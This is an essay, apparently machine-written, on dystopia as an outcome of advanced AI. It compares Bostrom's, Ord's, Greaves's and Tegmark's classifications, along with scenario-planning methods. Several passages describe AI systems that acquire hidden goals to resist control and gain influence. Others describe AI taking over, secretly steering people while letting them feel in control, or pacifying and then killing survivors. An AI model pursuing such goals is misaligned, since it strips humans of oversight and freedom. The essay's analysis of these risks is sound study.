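# Dystopia as a failure mode in scenarios of advanced AI

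## What a dystopia is in scenario analysis

In writing about advanced AI, a dystopia is a future in which civilisation survives in a very bad form. People are still alive, perhaps in great numbers or in comfort, but they live under an order that most outsiders would find terrible. The usual example is a dictatorship that uses machines to watch every citizen. Researchers who classify the ways AI could go wrong distinguish dystopias from human extinction, and usually also from futures that are merely disappointing. They disagree about which futures qualify. Some count only regimes that nobody could ever overthrow, while others count any world in which AI has left most people clearly worse off. These distinctions matter in practice because a measure meant to prevent one bad outcome can make another more likely. For example, putting all advanced AI under a single government might reduce the chance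 of an accident but also make dictatorship much easier.

### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, which need not be its author's forecast. Climate researchers have long made this distinction. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate science, defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future, with no likelihood attached, whereas a forecast gives the outcomes its makers consider most likely.

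*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, is a scenario set, meaning several scenarios built together to cover different answers to the same uncertain questions. Its five scenarios range from one in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected to one in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and resists human control. The Office does not estimate how likely each one is.

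Scenario analysts distrust odds because of how forecasting models work. Forecasters extend past trends, and they can vary an input like GDP growth to get high, middle and low results, but they assume that the system as a whole keeps working the same way. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's manual for policymakers, argues that over longer periods the system itself changes and the model becomes unreliable. Machines that can do most office work would be such a change.

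A dystopia's inclusion in a scenario set therefore shows only that somebody could tell a coherent story about it. Three dystopias in a set of ten scenarios do not imply a 30% chance of dystopia. The Government Office for Science also writes its scenarios as if the UK government did nothing in response, so that officials can test policies against them. Real governments do respond, so these scenarios may well be grimmer than what their writers expect.

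Some scenarios, however, are forecasts. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) call *AI 2027*, their story about the arrival of superhuman AI, a best guess and name "predictive accuracy" as their goal. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level general AI to arrive, but their median dates, by which they gave it even odds of having arrived, were somewhat later.

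In a recommendation, the writer describes what people should do and claims only that they could do it. In the AI Futures Project's later story *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the story "a recommendation, not a prediction", though they think the plan is plausible enough to aim for. A good ending in a story like that is weak evidence about where the world is heading.

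### Three ways of building scenarios

One method is to collect many imagined futures and sort them by their features. The futurist Jim Dator did this with existing images of the future and found four recurring types: continued growth, decline and collapse, a disciplined society that adapts to limits under a hierarchical order, and transformation by new technology or social change. The Government Office for Science offers these types to planners as ready-made starting points. Someone sorting AI futures would group them by whether humans survive and who is in charge, then name each group. The result is a classification of endings, which can be quite complete but include almost nothing about how the world reaches them.

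The classic workshop method crosses two uncertain variables. Participants list the forces that drive change in their area and map them by importance and certainty. They keep the forces that are important and uncertain, and rewrite each as a line between two opposite results, such as high, steady productivity growth and low, fluctuating growth. Then they choose two independent lines and cross them to make four boxes, each of which becomes a world to describe. In a project on how British society might reach net-zero emissions, the Office crossed growth and technical progress with social cohesion and trust in institutions, which produced worlds such as "Atomised Society" and "Slow Lane Society". For AI, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), crosses the speed of progress with how far one developer dominates.

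Two variables are few for a subject like AI, but planners can use more if they discard most of the resulting combinations. The Government Office for Science began its first AI scenarios in 2023 with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those whose parts could not plausibly occur together, which left 13, and had experts vote for the five they found most diverse and informative.

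A scenario can also be a single branching story. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote forwards in time, period by period, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They then wrote a second branch with a more hopeful ending, starting from roughly the same premises. Readers can see how each event leads to the next and which decision made the difference, but two endings leave out most of what could happen.

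The choice of method affects whether a dystopia appears. Analysts who sort endings normally give dystopia its own group, while those who cross variables get one only if a corner of the grid happens to be that bad. The Government Office for Science tells workshop leaders to steer away from dystopias. When discussion drifts towards an extreme, they should ask about the upside, and they should not give an ugly name to a scenario they dislike. The Office expects most futures to mix the appealing with the disturbing. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) similarly criticises debates that focus only on the utopian and dystopian extremes and leave the large space between them unexplored, which he calls "the half pipe of doom", a phrase borrowed from the biologist Drew Endy.

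This seems right for ordinary planning, but it is less convincing when the worry is a bad state that might never end, because an unlikely but permanent outcome can matter more than several likelier, milder ones. In its own manual, the Office asks planners to consider some extreme outcomes, on the grounds that history contains radical shifts.

### Failure modes and the terms for them

A failure mode is a distinct way the development of AI could end badly. It has two parts, which writers sometimes confuse. The outcome is the state the world ends in, and the pathway is the chain of events that leads there. For example, a police state is an outcome, and a coup, a war and twenty years of emergency laws are all pathways to it. A country that is protected against coups may still become a police state through emergency laws.

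An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, and misaligned otherwise. For a lasting solution to alignment, CFG requires a known method that robustly makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even when the systems are too capable for humans to give them accurate feedback. Those goals may not be good for anyone else. A perfectly aligned system that belongs to a tyrant, for example, does what the tyrant wants. So a technical solution to alignment would close some pathways to a bad future but leave others open, or even make them easier to follow.

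This gives two outcomes that people living in them might struggle to tell apart. In an AI takeover, AI systems hold decisive power instead of humans. In power concentration, a few humans hold it because they control AI. Take-Off, the most extreme future in the Government Office for Science's set, contains the beginnings of both. The leading AI systems have acquired hidden goals during training, including resisting control and gaining influence, and they already have significant control over critical systems. The United States controls access to these leading AI systems, with China close behind, and both countries neglect safety to go faster. In the Office's description of 2030, neither process is complete.

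Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that has become nearly impossible to change. A takeover or a human dictatorship could produce it. It might also arise without any ruler through gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

### From fiction to classification

The word dystopia comes from politics and literature. Thomas More coined "utopia" in 1516 for an ideal society, and John Stuart Mill reversed it in an 1868 speech to Parliament, calling the government "dys-topians" over its Irish land policy because what they favoured was too bad to be practicable. In everyday use a dystopia is any society in which people lead wretched, frightened or dehumanised lives. The best-known novels differ in what makes the society bad. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* a party rules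 by surveillance and fear. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* the state conditions the lower classes to be satisfied with their position, and not much misery is visible. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* everyone has material plenty, but almost nobody has meaningful work. The society in each of these books still functions, unlike in stories about survivors in the ruins. The novelists exaggerated something in their own time in order to criticise it, and did not need to show that such a society could arise from the present one or that it would last.

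Scenario writers need a narrower definition, in which people survive and the problem is how they live, who rules them and whether anyone can undo it. Avin describes two bad futures. In one, robotic armies without compassion and propaganda tailored to every individual leave the future in the hands of a "power-hungry, ruthless few, with no hope of freedom or revolution". In the other, which he calls worse still, humans fail to align a superintelligent system and its relentless optimisation makes the planet uninhabitable. Avin places both at the dystopian extreme, as most people would, but only the first fits the narrower definition, because nobody survives the second.

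A dystopia is worse if it is permanent. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for an intact civilisation locked into a terrible form with little or no value. He counts it as an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential by extinction or by other means. Many unattractive futures are too mild to count as dystopias. In the slowest of the scenarios from the Government Office for Science, AI adds little to economic growth, fake media erode trust in elections, and many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and romance. But citizens can still vote, organise and change course, so this world is not a dystopia on most definitions.

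### Five questions for every case

Because authors draw these lines in different places, it helps to put the same questions to each scenario.

1. Do humans survive? If not, the outcome is extinction, however unpleasant the years before it were.
2. Who or what holds power? It may be AI systems, a few people, a broad public, or nobody in particular.
3. Do the people living there want it? This is the hardest to answer, since a regime that can shape what people want can manufacture a yes.
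4. Can it be reversed? A bad decade and a bad eternity may look the same on any given day.
5. Did anyone intend it? The answer bears mostly on prevention. Laws and rival powers can restrain a would-be dictator, but there may be no such person to restrain.

Suppose a rich society lives under total AI surveillance. Every household has a generous income and good medical care, and crime has almost disappeared. AI systems read all messages, track everyone on the streets with cameras, and alert a robotic police force to anything unusual.

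Humans survive in this scenario, so it is not extinction, but the description leaves open who holds power. If a small council directs the surveillance, this is power concentration. If the AI systems stopped obeying the council years ago and keep it in place only for appearances, this is an AI takeover, though daily life could be identical in both cases. If an elected parliament can inspect the systems and switch them off, it is neither, and some people would hesitate to call it a dystopia.

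Suppose next that nine in ten citizens tell a pollster they are content. They may mean it, since safety and money matter a great deal. But they know the system monitors their answers, and it can also send each of them messages designed to keep them content. Better evidence would be whether they are allowed to leave, and whether those who leave ever come back.

A dystopia of this kind looks difficult to reverse from the inside. Opponents of earlier dictatorships could meet in secret, and soldiers sometimes refused to fire. In this scenario, cameras prevent secret meetings, and the regime replaces soldiers with robots that always follow orders. Pressure from free countries might still work, so the chance of reversal depends a good deal on whether the regime governs one country or the whole world.

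A party may have planned such a society from the start. Officials could just as easily have bought the first system to catch bank fraud, then extended it to terrorism and later to tax, without ever deciding to abolish private life. The people living there would be no freer in the second case, but because it can happen without a plan, anyone hoping to prevent it would have to monitor procurement contracts as well as would-be dictators.

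## Bostrom and Ord: dystopia as a permanent loss

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Dystopias fall under the second half of this definition, since people can survive and still lose nearly everything their descendants might have had.

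Bostrom graded risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity. A risk is endurable if people can recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it. It is terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good, ending their hope of the kind of life they wanted. A life sentence is terminal in this sense, although the prisoner goes on living. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover, but one that lasted forever would be an existential disaster.

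### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired partly by T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang.

- **Bang:** intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, by accident or by someone's design.
- **Crunch:** human life continues in some form but can never develop into posthumanity, his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and greater abilities.
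- **Shriek:** some form of posthumanity arises, but it is only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- **Whimper:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or almost disappeared.

One kind of shriek is a repressive global regime, in which an intolerant world government, perhaps acting on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, becomes stable and allows only a small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. A small group might form such a government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. In another kind, a superintelligence takes over with faulty goals. In a third, a person's mind is copied into a computer, makes itself far more intelligent than everyone else, and stops others from doing the same. Power concentration and AI takeover are both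 shrieks because in each the future reflects one narrow set of preferences.

Some tyrannies are crunches, however. A fundamentalist movement that came to rule the world could stop technological progress for good if it had the surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. Bostrom gives *Brave New World* as the well-known case. A tyranny's class depends on the level of technology it permits, which may make little difference to the dissidents it imprisons. Bostrom judged crunches much less probable than bangs, but thought shrieks had a substantial probability.

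### The revised classes of 2013

Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, dropped posthumanity as the dividing line and put technological maturity in its place. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly achieve. The four new classes depend on whether humanity gets there and in what condition:

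- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation may collapse and not recover, level off on a plateau, or go through collapse and recovery again and again.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". It may never put its technology to good use, or it may do so briefly in a state that is bound to decay.
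- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them.

Bostrom calls this scheme improved, and a comparison of the definitions suggests why. A bang had to be fairly sudden, so ordinary humans dying out over several centuries did not fit any class. The new extinction class covers extinction at any speed. Whimpers included both civilisations that decay because of how people set them up and civilisations that hostile aliens destroy. Separating these is useful because people alive today can influence the set-up but can do nothing about the aliens. Whether a society is technologically mature is also a factual question, unlike whether enhanced beings have realised enough of what is desirable.

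Bostrom also changed where permanence fits in the scheme. In 2002 it was part of a risk's intensity, because a terminal harm was an irreversible one. In 2013 he made it part of scope, which he extended beyond "global" to include harms that last for numerous generations and harms that affect all, or almost all, future generations, and only the latter can be existential.

Neither version has a class called dystopia. The 2013 version classifies a stable world regime that blocks new technology as a plateau, which is a form of stagnation, and a repressive regime with mature technology as a flawed realisation.

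### A branch for dystopia

In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by which aspect of the future they lock in. Extinction is a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse is a world without civilisation. His third category, unrecoverable dystopia, groups together regimes that Bostrom divides by their technology. Bostrom counts some of these regimes as stagnation, along with ruined societies, which Ord keeps separate. The table below applies the three schemes to the same worlds.

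| World | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Survivors of a war never rebuild industry | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| A cruel world government stops technology for good | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| A few people use the first superintelligence to impose their narrow values forever | Shriek | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
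| A world tyranny falls after ten years | Not existential | Not existential | Not existential |

Ord further divides dystopias into three types by how many of the people living in them want them. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, explains the types with examples from other writers.

An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. Each citizen obeys because the others would kill him if he stopped, since refusing to take part in the killing also breaks a rule. All of them hate the system, but no one can safely be the first to leave it. The example is contrived, but markets and arms races can trap people in much the same way. Gradual disempowerment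 would be a case involving AI.

In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the familiar example, and the EA Forum entry suggests North Korea as an arguable example within a single country.

A desired dystopia is the hardest type to recognise because most people want it. The entry uses Bostrom's idea that people might hand over more and more activity to AI systems or to digital copies of human minds. If computers cannot have experiences, or if competition eliminates experience as inefficient, the result could be a rich and intricate civilisation in which nobody feels anything. Its inhabitants might still insist that their lives were worth living. This is a slightly odd example of a desired world, since it is doubtful that beings without experiences want anything, although the people who took each step towards it presumably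 wanted to.

In a cleaner case, Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could choose a future that looked best at the time but was dismally flawed.

The three types call for different kinds of prevention. Rival powers can resist a would-be tyrant, and a treaty or a common rule might free people from a system they all hate. Neither helps much in a desired dystopia, because nobody there wants to change it, so the only protection is better judgement before the choice becomes final.

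### Why permanence matters so much

The case for grouping a permanent dystopia with extinction rests on an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and the survivors' descendants could live during that time.

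If extinction is bad mainly because it destroys the future, then other ways of losing the future should be about as bad. With a billion people alive at any one time, a billion years would hold 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. A ten-year world tyranny would take up a hundred-millionth of that period, while a permanent one would take up all of it. By this reckoning, a regime's duration matters far more than its cruelty, at least as long as most lives under it are worth living.

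That exception is important for dystopias. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that on some theories of value there are states much worse than death, and that one could add a "hellish" grade of severity for them, but he does not explore the idea. His main recommendation, which he calls maxipok, does not include the distinction either. It is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, but someone who followed it strictly would reject a measure that cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raised the chance of permanent tyranny by two. If the tyranny would be hellish, even an equal exchange would be a bad one, but maxipok would give no reason to reject it.

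Bostrom worries that someone will one day discover an easy way to cause enormous destruction against which there is no defence. Watching everybody might then be the only way to prevent disaster. But he warns that such extensive global surveillance would create a serious existential risk of its own by making a repressive totalitarian regime possible. In 2002 he had been more positive about surveillance, listing it among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously. He admitted even then that dictators could use it, and he wanted citizens to be able to monitor those doing the surveillance.

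By the same reasoning, some pleasant worlds count as catastrophes. In Bostrom's definition, a realisation is dismally flawed if it "enables the realization of but a small part of the value" that was otherwise attainable, so nobody has to be miserable. He allows that a future might contain vast numbers of very happy minds and still lack some crucial ingredient of the best future. The EA Forum entry gives the example of a world where everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, could consider this a dystopia, because a world optimised for good experiences would contain enormously more happiness.

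Most people would not call that a dystopia, and in the ordinary sense of the word it isn't one. The argument shows at most that a pleasant world can be a very great loss.

### A happy civilisation that stays on Earth

In one hypothetical future, humanity lives in peace and prosperity on Earth, with a billion people in each generation, nearly all of them content. They never settle another planet, and they die out after a billion years, when the brightening Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

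Suppose first that they never learn how to leave. In Bostrom's 2013 scheme this is permanent stagnation on a plateau, however happy they are. If his definitions are read literally, it is also human extinction, since they die out before reaching maturity. The two classes stay separate only if we date the catastrophe to when reaching maturity became impossible, rather than to when the last person died.

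A billion people living for a billion years makes 10¹⁸ years of life. Bostrom's lower bound for the biological human life that the reachable universe could support is 10³⁴ years. On these figures, the happy civilisation achieves one part in ten thousand trillion of the life that was possible. Bostrom's estimate depends on debatable guesses about how many stars could have a habitable planet, but even if it were a million times too high, the fraction would be only one in ten billion.

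Now suppose they could leave whenever they wished but prefer to stay. Bostrom counts a civilisation as mature if it could easily and quickly develop the relevant technologies, even if it never uses them, so this is no longer stagnation. It is also not human extinction in his sense when the Sun kills them, because they reached maturity first. The remaining category is flawed realisation, which requires the flaw to be both dismal and irremediable. Someone who adds up the value of all lives will call it dismal, but others may disagree because they think a good civilisation need not be large. The flaw is not irremediable until very late, because any generation before then could change its mind.

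The verdict therefore depends partly on whether staying was a choice, and Ord's wording makes the case even harder to classify. These people may have lost nearly all of humanity's potential, which Ord defines as an existential catastrophe. But he describes a dystopia as "a terrible form, with little or no value", which is a strange description of a billion contented years. The case fits his dystopia branch only if "little value" means little compared with what was possible.

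### Lost potential and lost expected value

The case of the people who could leave but never do also shows that the word "potential" is ambiguous. A splendid future stays open to them for hundreds of millions of years but is very unlikely throughout. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the available definitions and argues that how likely good futures are is what matters, and that their mere possibility is not enough.

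She considers a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world. There is around a 1% chance that people will overthrow it, and otherwise it will last until humanity dies out. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, immediate extinction 0, and a future under the dictatorship 2, because some lives in it are still worth living. Suppose also that before the takeover humanity has a 50% chance of flourishing and a 50% chance of early extinction, and that it is sure to flourish if it overthrows the regime.

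| | Before the takeover | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of reaching it | 50% | 1% |
| Expected value | 50 | 2.98 |

Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their likelihood. After the takeover it is 1% of 100 plus 99% of 2, or 2.98. If potential means the best future that remains possible, the takeover did not reduce it and so was not an existential catastrophe. Measured by expected value, humanity has lost 94% of its potential.

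The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Imagine that the original example also included a one-in-a-million chance of a future worth 1,000. An event that ruled out that future would make the best possible future 90% worse, but it would lower expected value by only about a thousandth of a point, and hardly anyone would call it a catastrophe.

Greaves doubts that a possible future ever becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a freak quantum event might restore everyone. She also rejects defining potential as how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. Permanent dictatorship is frightening because people inside it will not follow the best policy, so assuming that they do leaves out the problem the definition was meant to describe. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value.

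Her test can be written as a formula. Let V be the expected value now, V(C) the expected value if event C happened, and V(X) the expected value if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X))

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable. In the example the left side is 47.02, while the right side is 45 at the stricter threshold and 25 at the looser one. The takeover counts on both.

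A dystopia also raises the question of whose probabilities to use. In another of Greaves's cases, "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else still hopes for a successful revolt. When the public finds out, its expectations for the future collapse, though the disaster happened when the regime took over. Greaves avoids counting the discovery as a second catastrophe by considering only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. Since the takeover caused the lock-in and the discovery only revealed it, only the takeover counts as a catastrophe.

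This is a clear improvement on "potential", but it requires probabilities, and nobody has a good way to estimate the chance that a world dictatorship with advanced AI would fall within, say, a thousand years.

### Whose idea of value?

The scheme seems to assume a disputed view of value. Bostrom assumes for simplicity that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs. The enormous figures for lost lives come from these assumptions. Many people think we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more people, so they don't consider an empty galaxy a great loss.

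Whether a future counts as an existential disaster can depend on the values used to judge it, as one of Bostrom's examples from 2002 shows. If much of what makes the future desirable is that people alive today get to enjoy it, then even a smooth arrival of a fully developed posthuman world eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, a shriek, because almost everyone now living would be dead by then. On other values the delay hardly matters, and Bostrom left the question open.

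In 2013 Bostrom acknowledged that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination are evaluative categories. He compared them with "democracy", a useful word that people sometimes cannot apply without making a value judgement. Nearly everybody would still call it a failure if a small population lived miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, surrounded by powerful technology it did not use. Bostrom also denied that an existential catastrophe must be bad by definition, since such a catastrophe might prevent a worse one.

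His better reply does not depend on his totals. If we do not know what the best future would be, we have good reason to preserve our ability to find out and to act on what we learn. A civilisation with greater knowledge, better judgement and more options could correct our mistakes about value, whereas a locked-in regime could not.

This argument gives a strong reason to fear an enforced dystopia, because a regime that suppresses dissent also suppresses the people who might discover that it is wrong. The argument is much weaker against the contented civilisation on Earth, which could spend a million years in free and careful debate and still decide to stay at home. Anyone who still calls that choice a catastrophe is relying on a particular view of value after all.

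Dystopia may be less controversial than extinction. Greaves notes that some people think early human extinction would not be very bad, either because of how they count future people or because of what humans do to other species. She expects that even they would probably accept a totalitarian takeover made possible by technology as an existential catastrophe. But this agreement does not extend to every kind of dystopia. The EA Forum entry points out that someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering might not see the civilisation without experiences as a disaster, since nobody in it suffers.

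### Does "unrecoverable" do any work?

Another objection is that permanence adds nothing. If a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape is still a catastrophe, then a catastrophe need not be strictly unrecoverable. On this view, the importance of an event depends on how much expected value it destroys. That is a matter of degree, which a sharp line between recoverable and unrecoverable worlds hides. The main premise comes from Greaves, who observes that definitions based on expected value do not, as they stand, require the loss to be permanent.

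She nonetheless keeps the word "permanent" in the definition she prefers, "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She explains why with a deliberately unrealistic case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and then dies, and by 2200 life is back to normal. With enough victims, this reduces expected value as much as extinction would. Requiring permanence excludes such cases and leaves the kinds of disaster that worry people in practice, which all depress welfare across the whole of the future. This defence is modest, but it seems to be the right one. The requirement is useful for directing attention, but permanence is not what makes the disaster bad.

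A dystopia can be unrecoverable without lasting forever. Bostrom argues that the longer a plateau continues, the more likely it is to end, either in progress towards technological maturity or in collapse and perhaps extinction. A dystopia is therefore unrecoverable if it makes collapse much more likely than progress. This is still a claim about probabilities, but it gives planners a reason to ask what would follow the regime as well as how long it would last.

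*A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, makes a smaller complaint, that one of the two uses of "permanent" in a definition of existential risk is redundant because a transgenerational risk is already permanent. The revised 2013 scale avoids this problem because it defines a transgenerational harm as one that affects numerous generations but may eventually end. A thousand-year tyranny would therefore qualify without being permanent.

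*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to the requirement on moral grounds. It calls Bostrom's bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and criticizes him for putting planetary violence and mass suffering in a lesser category. Bostrom did write in the same essay that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or unserious, and he counted genocide as terminal for the people it destroys. But he also described the worst catastrophes of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Anyone who sets priorities by maxipok alone would give a ten-year world tyranny far lower priority than a small chance of a permanent one. The critics are right that this ranking is a substantial moral claim that a definition cannot settle.

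### A taxonomy without dystopia

Ord compares different final states, while *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only futures in which all or almost all humans are killed. It sorts these futures by who, if anyone, intended to kill. Critch and Tsimerman wrote it to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask how it could happen.

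In the first of the five categories, nobody means to kill. In the other four, the intent belongs to states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI systems. A future that fits more than one category goes into the earliest that applies. If someone means to kill only some people but kills nearly everyone, the outcome still belongs in an intentional category, by analogy with how criminal law treats a murderer whose act kills bystanders. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates because they want to concentrate on more abrupt events.

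They illustrate each category with a story, and in two of the stories something like a dystopia precedes mass death. In the unintentional one, robots gain legal rights and take over nearly all work, and humans become a small minority of consumers and voters. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines, and most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side effects. In the story about AI intent, two AI systems win a world war with the help of human allies. They make the survivors' lives pleasant and entertaining, and many people fall in love with the machines that keep them quiet. Once the AI systems have built an economy that does not need people, they harvest the survivors for materials.

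If the machines in that last story had kept the survivors as contented pets, the taxonomy would not include that future, though Ord could call it an unrecoverable dystopia, perhaps even a desired one. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately limit the taxonomy to omnicide. Sorting these futures by intent helps in choosing how to prevent them, since a treaty between states would do little to stop a handful of terrorists. But Critch and Tsimerman also observe that any way of preventing omnicide requires somebody to hold the power to prevent it. Their paper does not address who should hold that power, or the danger that the holders will use it to build a dictatorship.

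## Tegmark's twelve futures after superintelligence

In *Life 3.0*, a popular book about the long-term future of AI, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) discusses at length worlds in which machines permanently keep people safe and comfortable, which a taxonomy of omnicide leaves out. The fifth chapter, "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years", describes twelve states the world might settle into after people have built superintelligence, or have failed or refused to build it.

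The table sorts the twelve futures by whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist and who is in control. It relies mainly on short definitions from *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Tegmark founded in 2014. A cyborg is part human and part machine, and an upload is a human mind copied into a computer.

| Scenario | Super-intelligence | Humans | In control | What happens |
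|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | No single party | Property rights keep the peace between humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | AI, openly | AI enforces strict rules, and most people approve |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | AI, in hiding | AI makes people happier but lets them feel in control |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Some | AI | Humans feel like zoo animals |
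| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Humans, within one limit | AI stops anyone from building another superintelligence |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | The AI's human captors | They use its inventions for good or ill |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | AI | AI gets rid of humans |
| Descendants | Yes | No | AI | AI replaces humans, who see it as a worthy heir |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Humans, cyborgs and uploads | They abolish property and guarantee everyone an income |
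| 1984 | No | Yes | A human surveillance state | The state bans certain AI research |
| Reversion | No | Yes | Humans | People return to a simple life in the style of the Amish |
| Self-destruction | No | No | Nobody | Humanity dies out by other means, such as nuclear war |

Humanity goes extinct in the conquerors, descendants and self-destruction scenarios, although the descendants scenario is unusually gentle. Several of the other scenarios are harder to classify. Innovation Vista, a consultancy, groups the zookeeper with the benevolent dictator as a friendly AI that wants to coexist with humans, but in Conn's summary the people in the zoo lament their fate.

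### Benevolent dictator and zookeeper

A benevolent AI dictator could avoid much of what makes human dictators terrible. The talk-show host quoted in The Blaze's *MIT's AI future scenarios range from Star Trek utopia to human extinction* imagines a perfectly fair ruler, free of corruption, and counts this future among the "pretty decent options".

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, calls a future under such an AI dystopian however kind the AI is. He draws on fellow philosopher Philip Pettit's view that you are unfree if someone can interfere in your choices arbitrarily, even if they never do. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person to respect your interests as you see them. For example, a dog whose kind owner lets it roam the house has that freedom only as long as the owner allows it.

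Sparrow considers two replies. The first is that an AI could ask people what they want and then do it, as a civil service does. He answers that citizens must also be able to check a ruler that stops listening and, as a last resort, overthrow it. But writers who worry about superintelligence assume that it could defeat any such attempt. The second reply is that engineers could make an AI that never wants to act against humanity. Sparrow thinks people would still be at its mercy as long as it could harm them if it ever wanted to. They would be free only if the AI were incapable of wanting to, and he doubts that anyone could ensure that. Even if someone did, the AI's fixed idea of human interests might differ from what humans themselves want.

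Tegmark made a more comforting comparison in a 2017 Science Friday radio interview, *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* One-year-olds live with far more intelligent beings and are fine, he said, because their parents' goals are aligned with theirs. But children grow up, and good parents want them to. Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) replies to Sparrow, arguing that domination by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad.

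Sparrow seems to show that people under a benevolent dictator would lose their freedom. But to call their world a dystopia, he also has to assume that no amount of health, safety and leisure could make up for that loss. Under his test, the protector god scenario would also be a dystopia, and arguably so would the libertarian utopia, where property rights protect humans only while much stronger neighbours respect them. A milder test would be whether people can remove the ruler in practice. An AI that stood down after losing a referendum would pass, though Sparrow could fairly object that it would keep its promise to stand down only as long as it chose to.

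The zookeeper has the same power over people as the dictator. Unlike people in the conqueror scenario, its captives are alive and perhaps safe and well fed. But they are unhappy, and the AI keeps only some humans, presumably for its own purposes. Someone who judges a society by how its members feel would call the zoo a dystopia and the benevolent dictatorship a success, but in Sparrow's view both make humans into pets.

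If the zookeeper put a mood-lifting drug in the water, its captives might stop lamenting and come to approve of their keeper without gaining any rights. It would be odd to say the drug had ended the dystopia. This favours Sparrow's view, at least where a ruler can make its subjects approve of it. The drugged zoo would be close to what Ord calls a desired dystopia.

### The enslaved god

Humans who confine a superintelligence could use its inventions and still control their own future. Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* with a story about how this might begin. A secretive team inside a technology company builds an AI called Prometheus that is very good at programming other AI systems. The team launches it on a Friday morning, and by nightfall it has redesigned itself several times.

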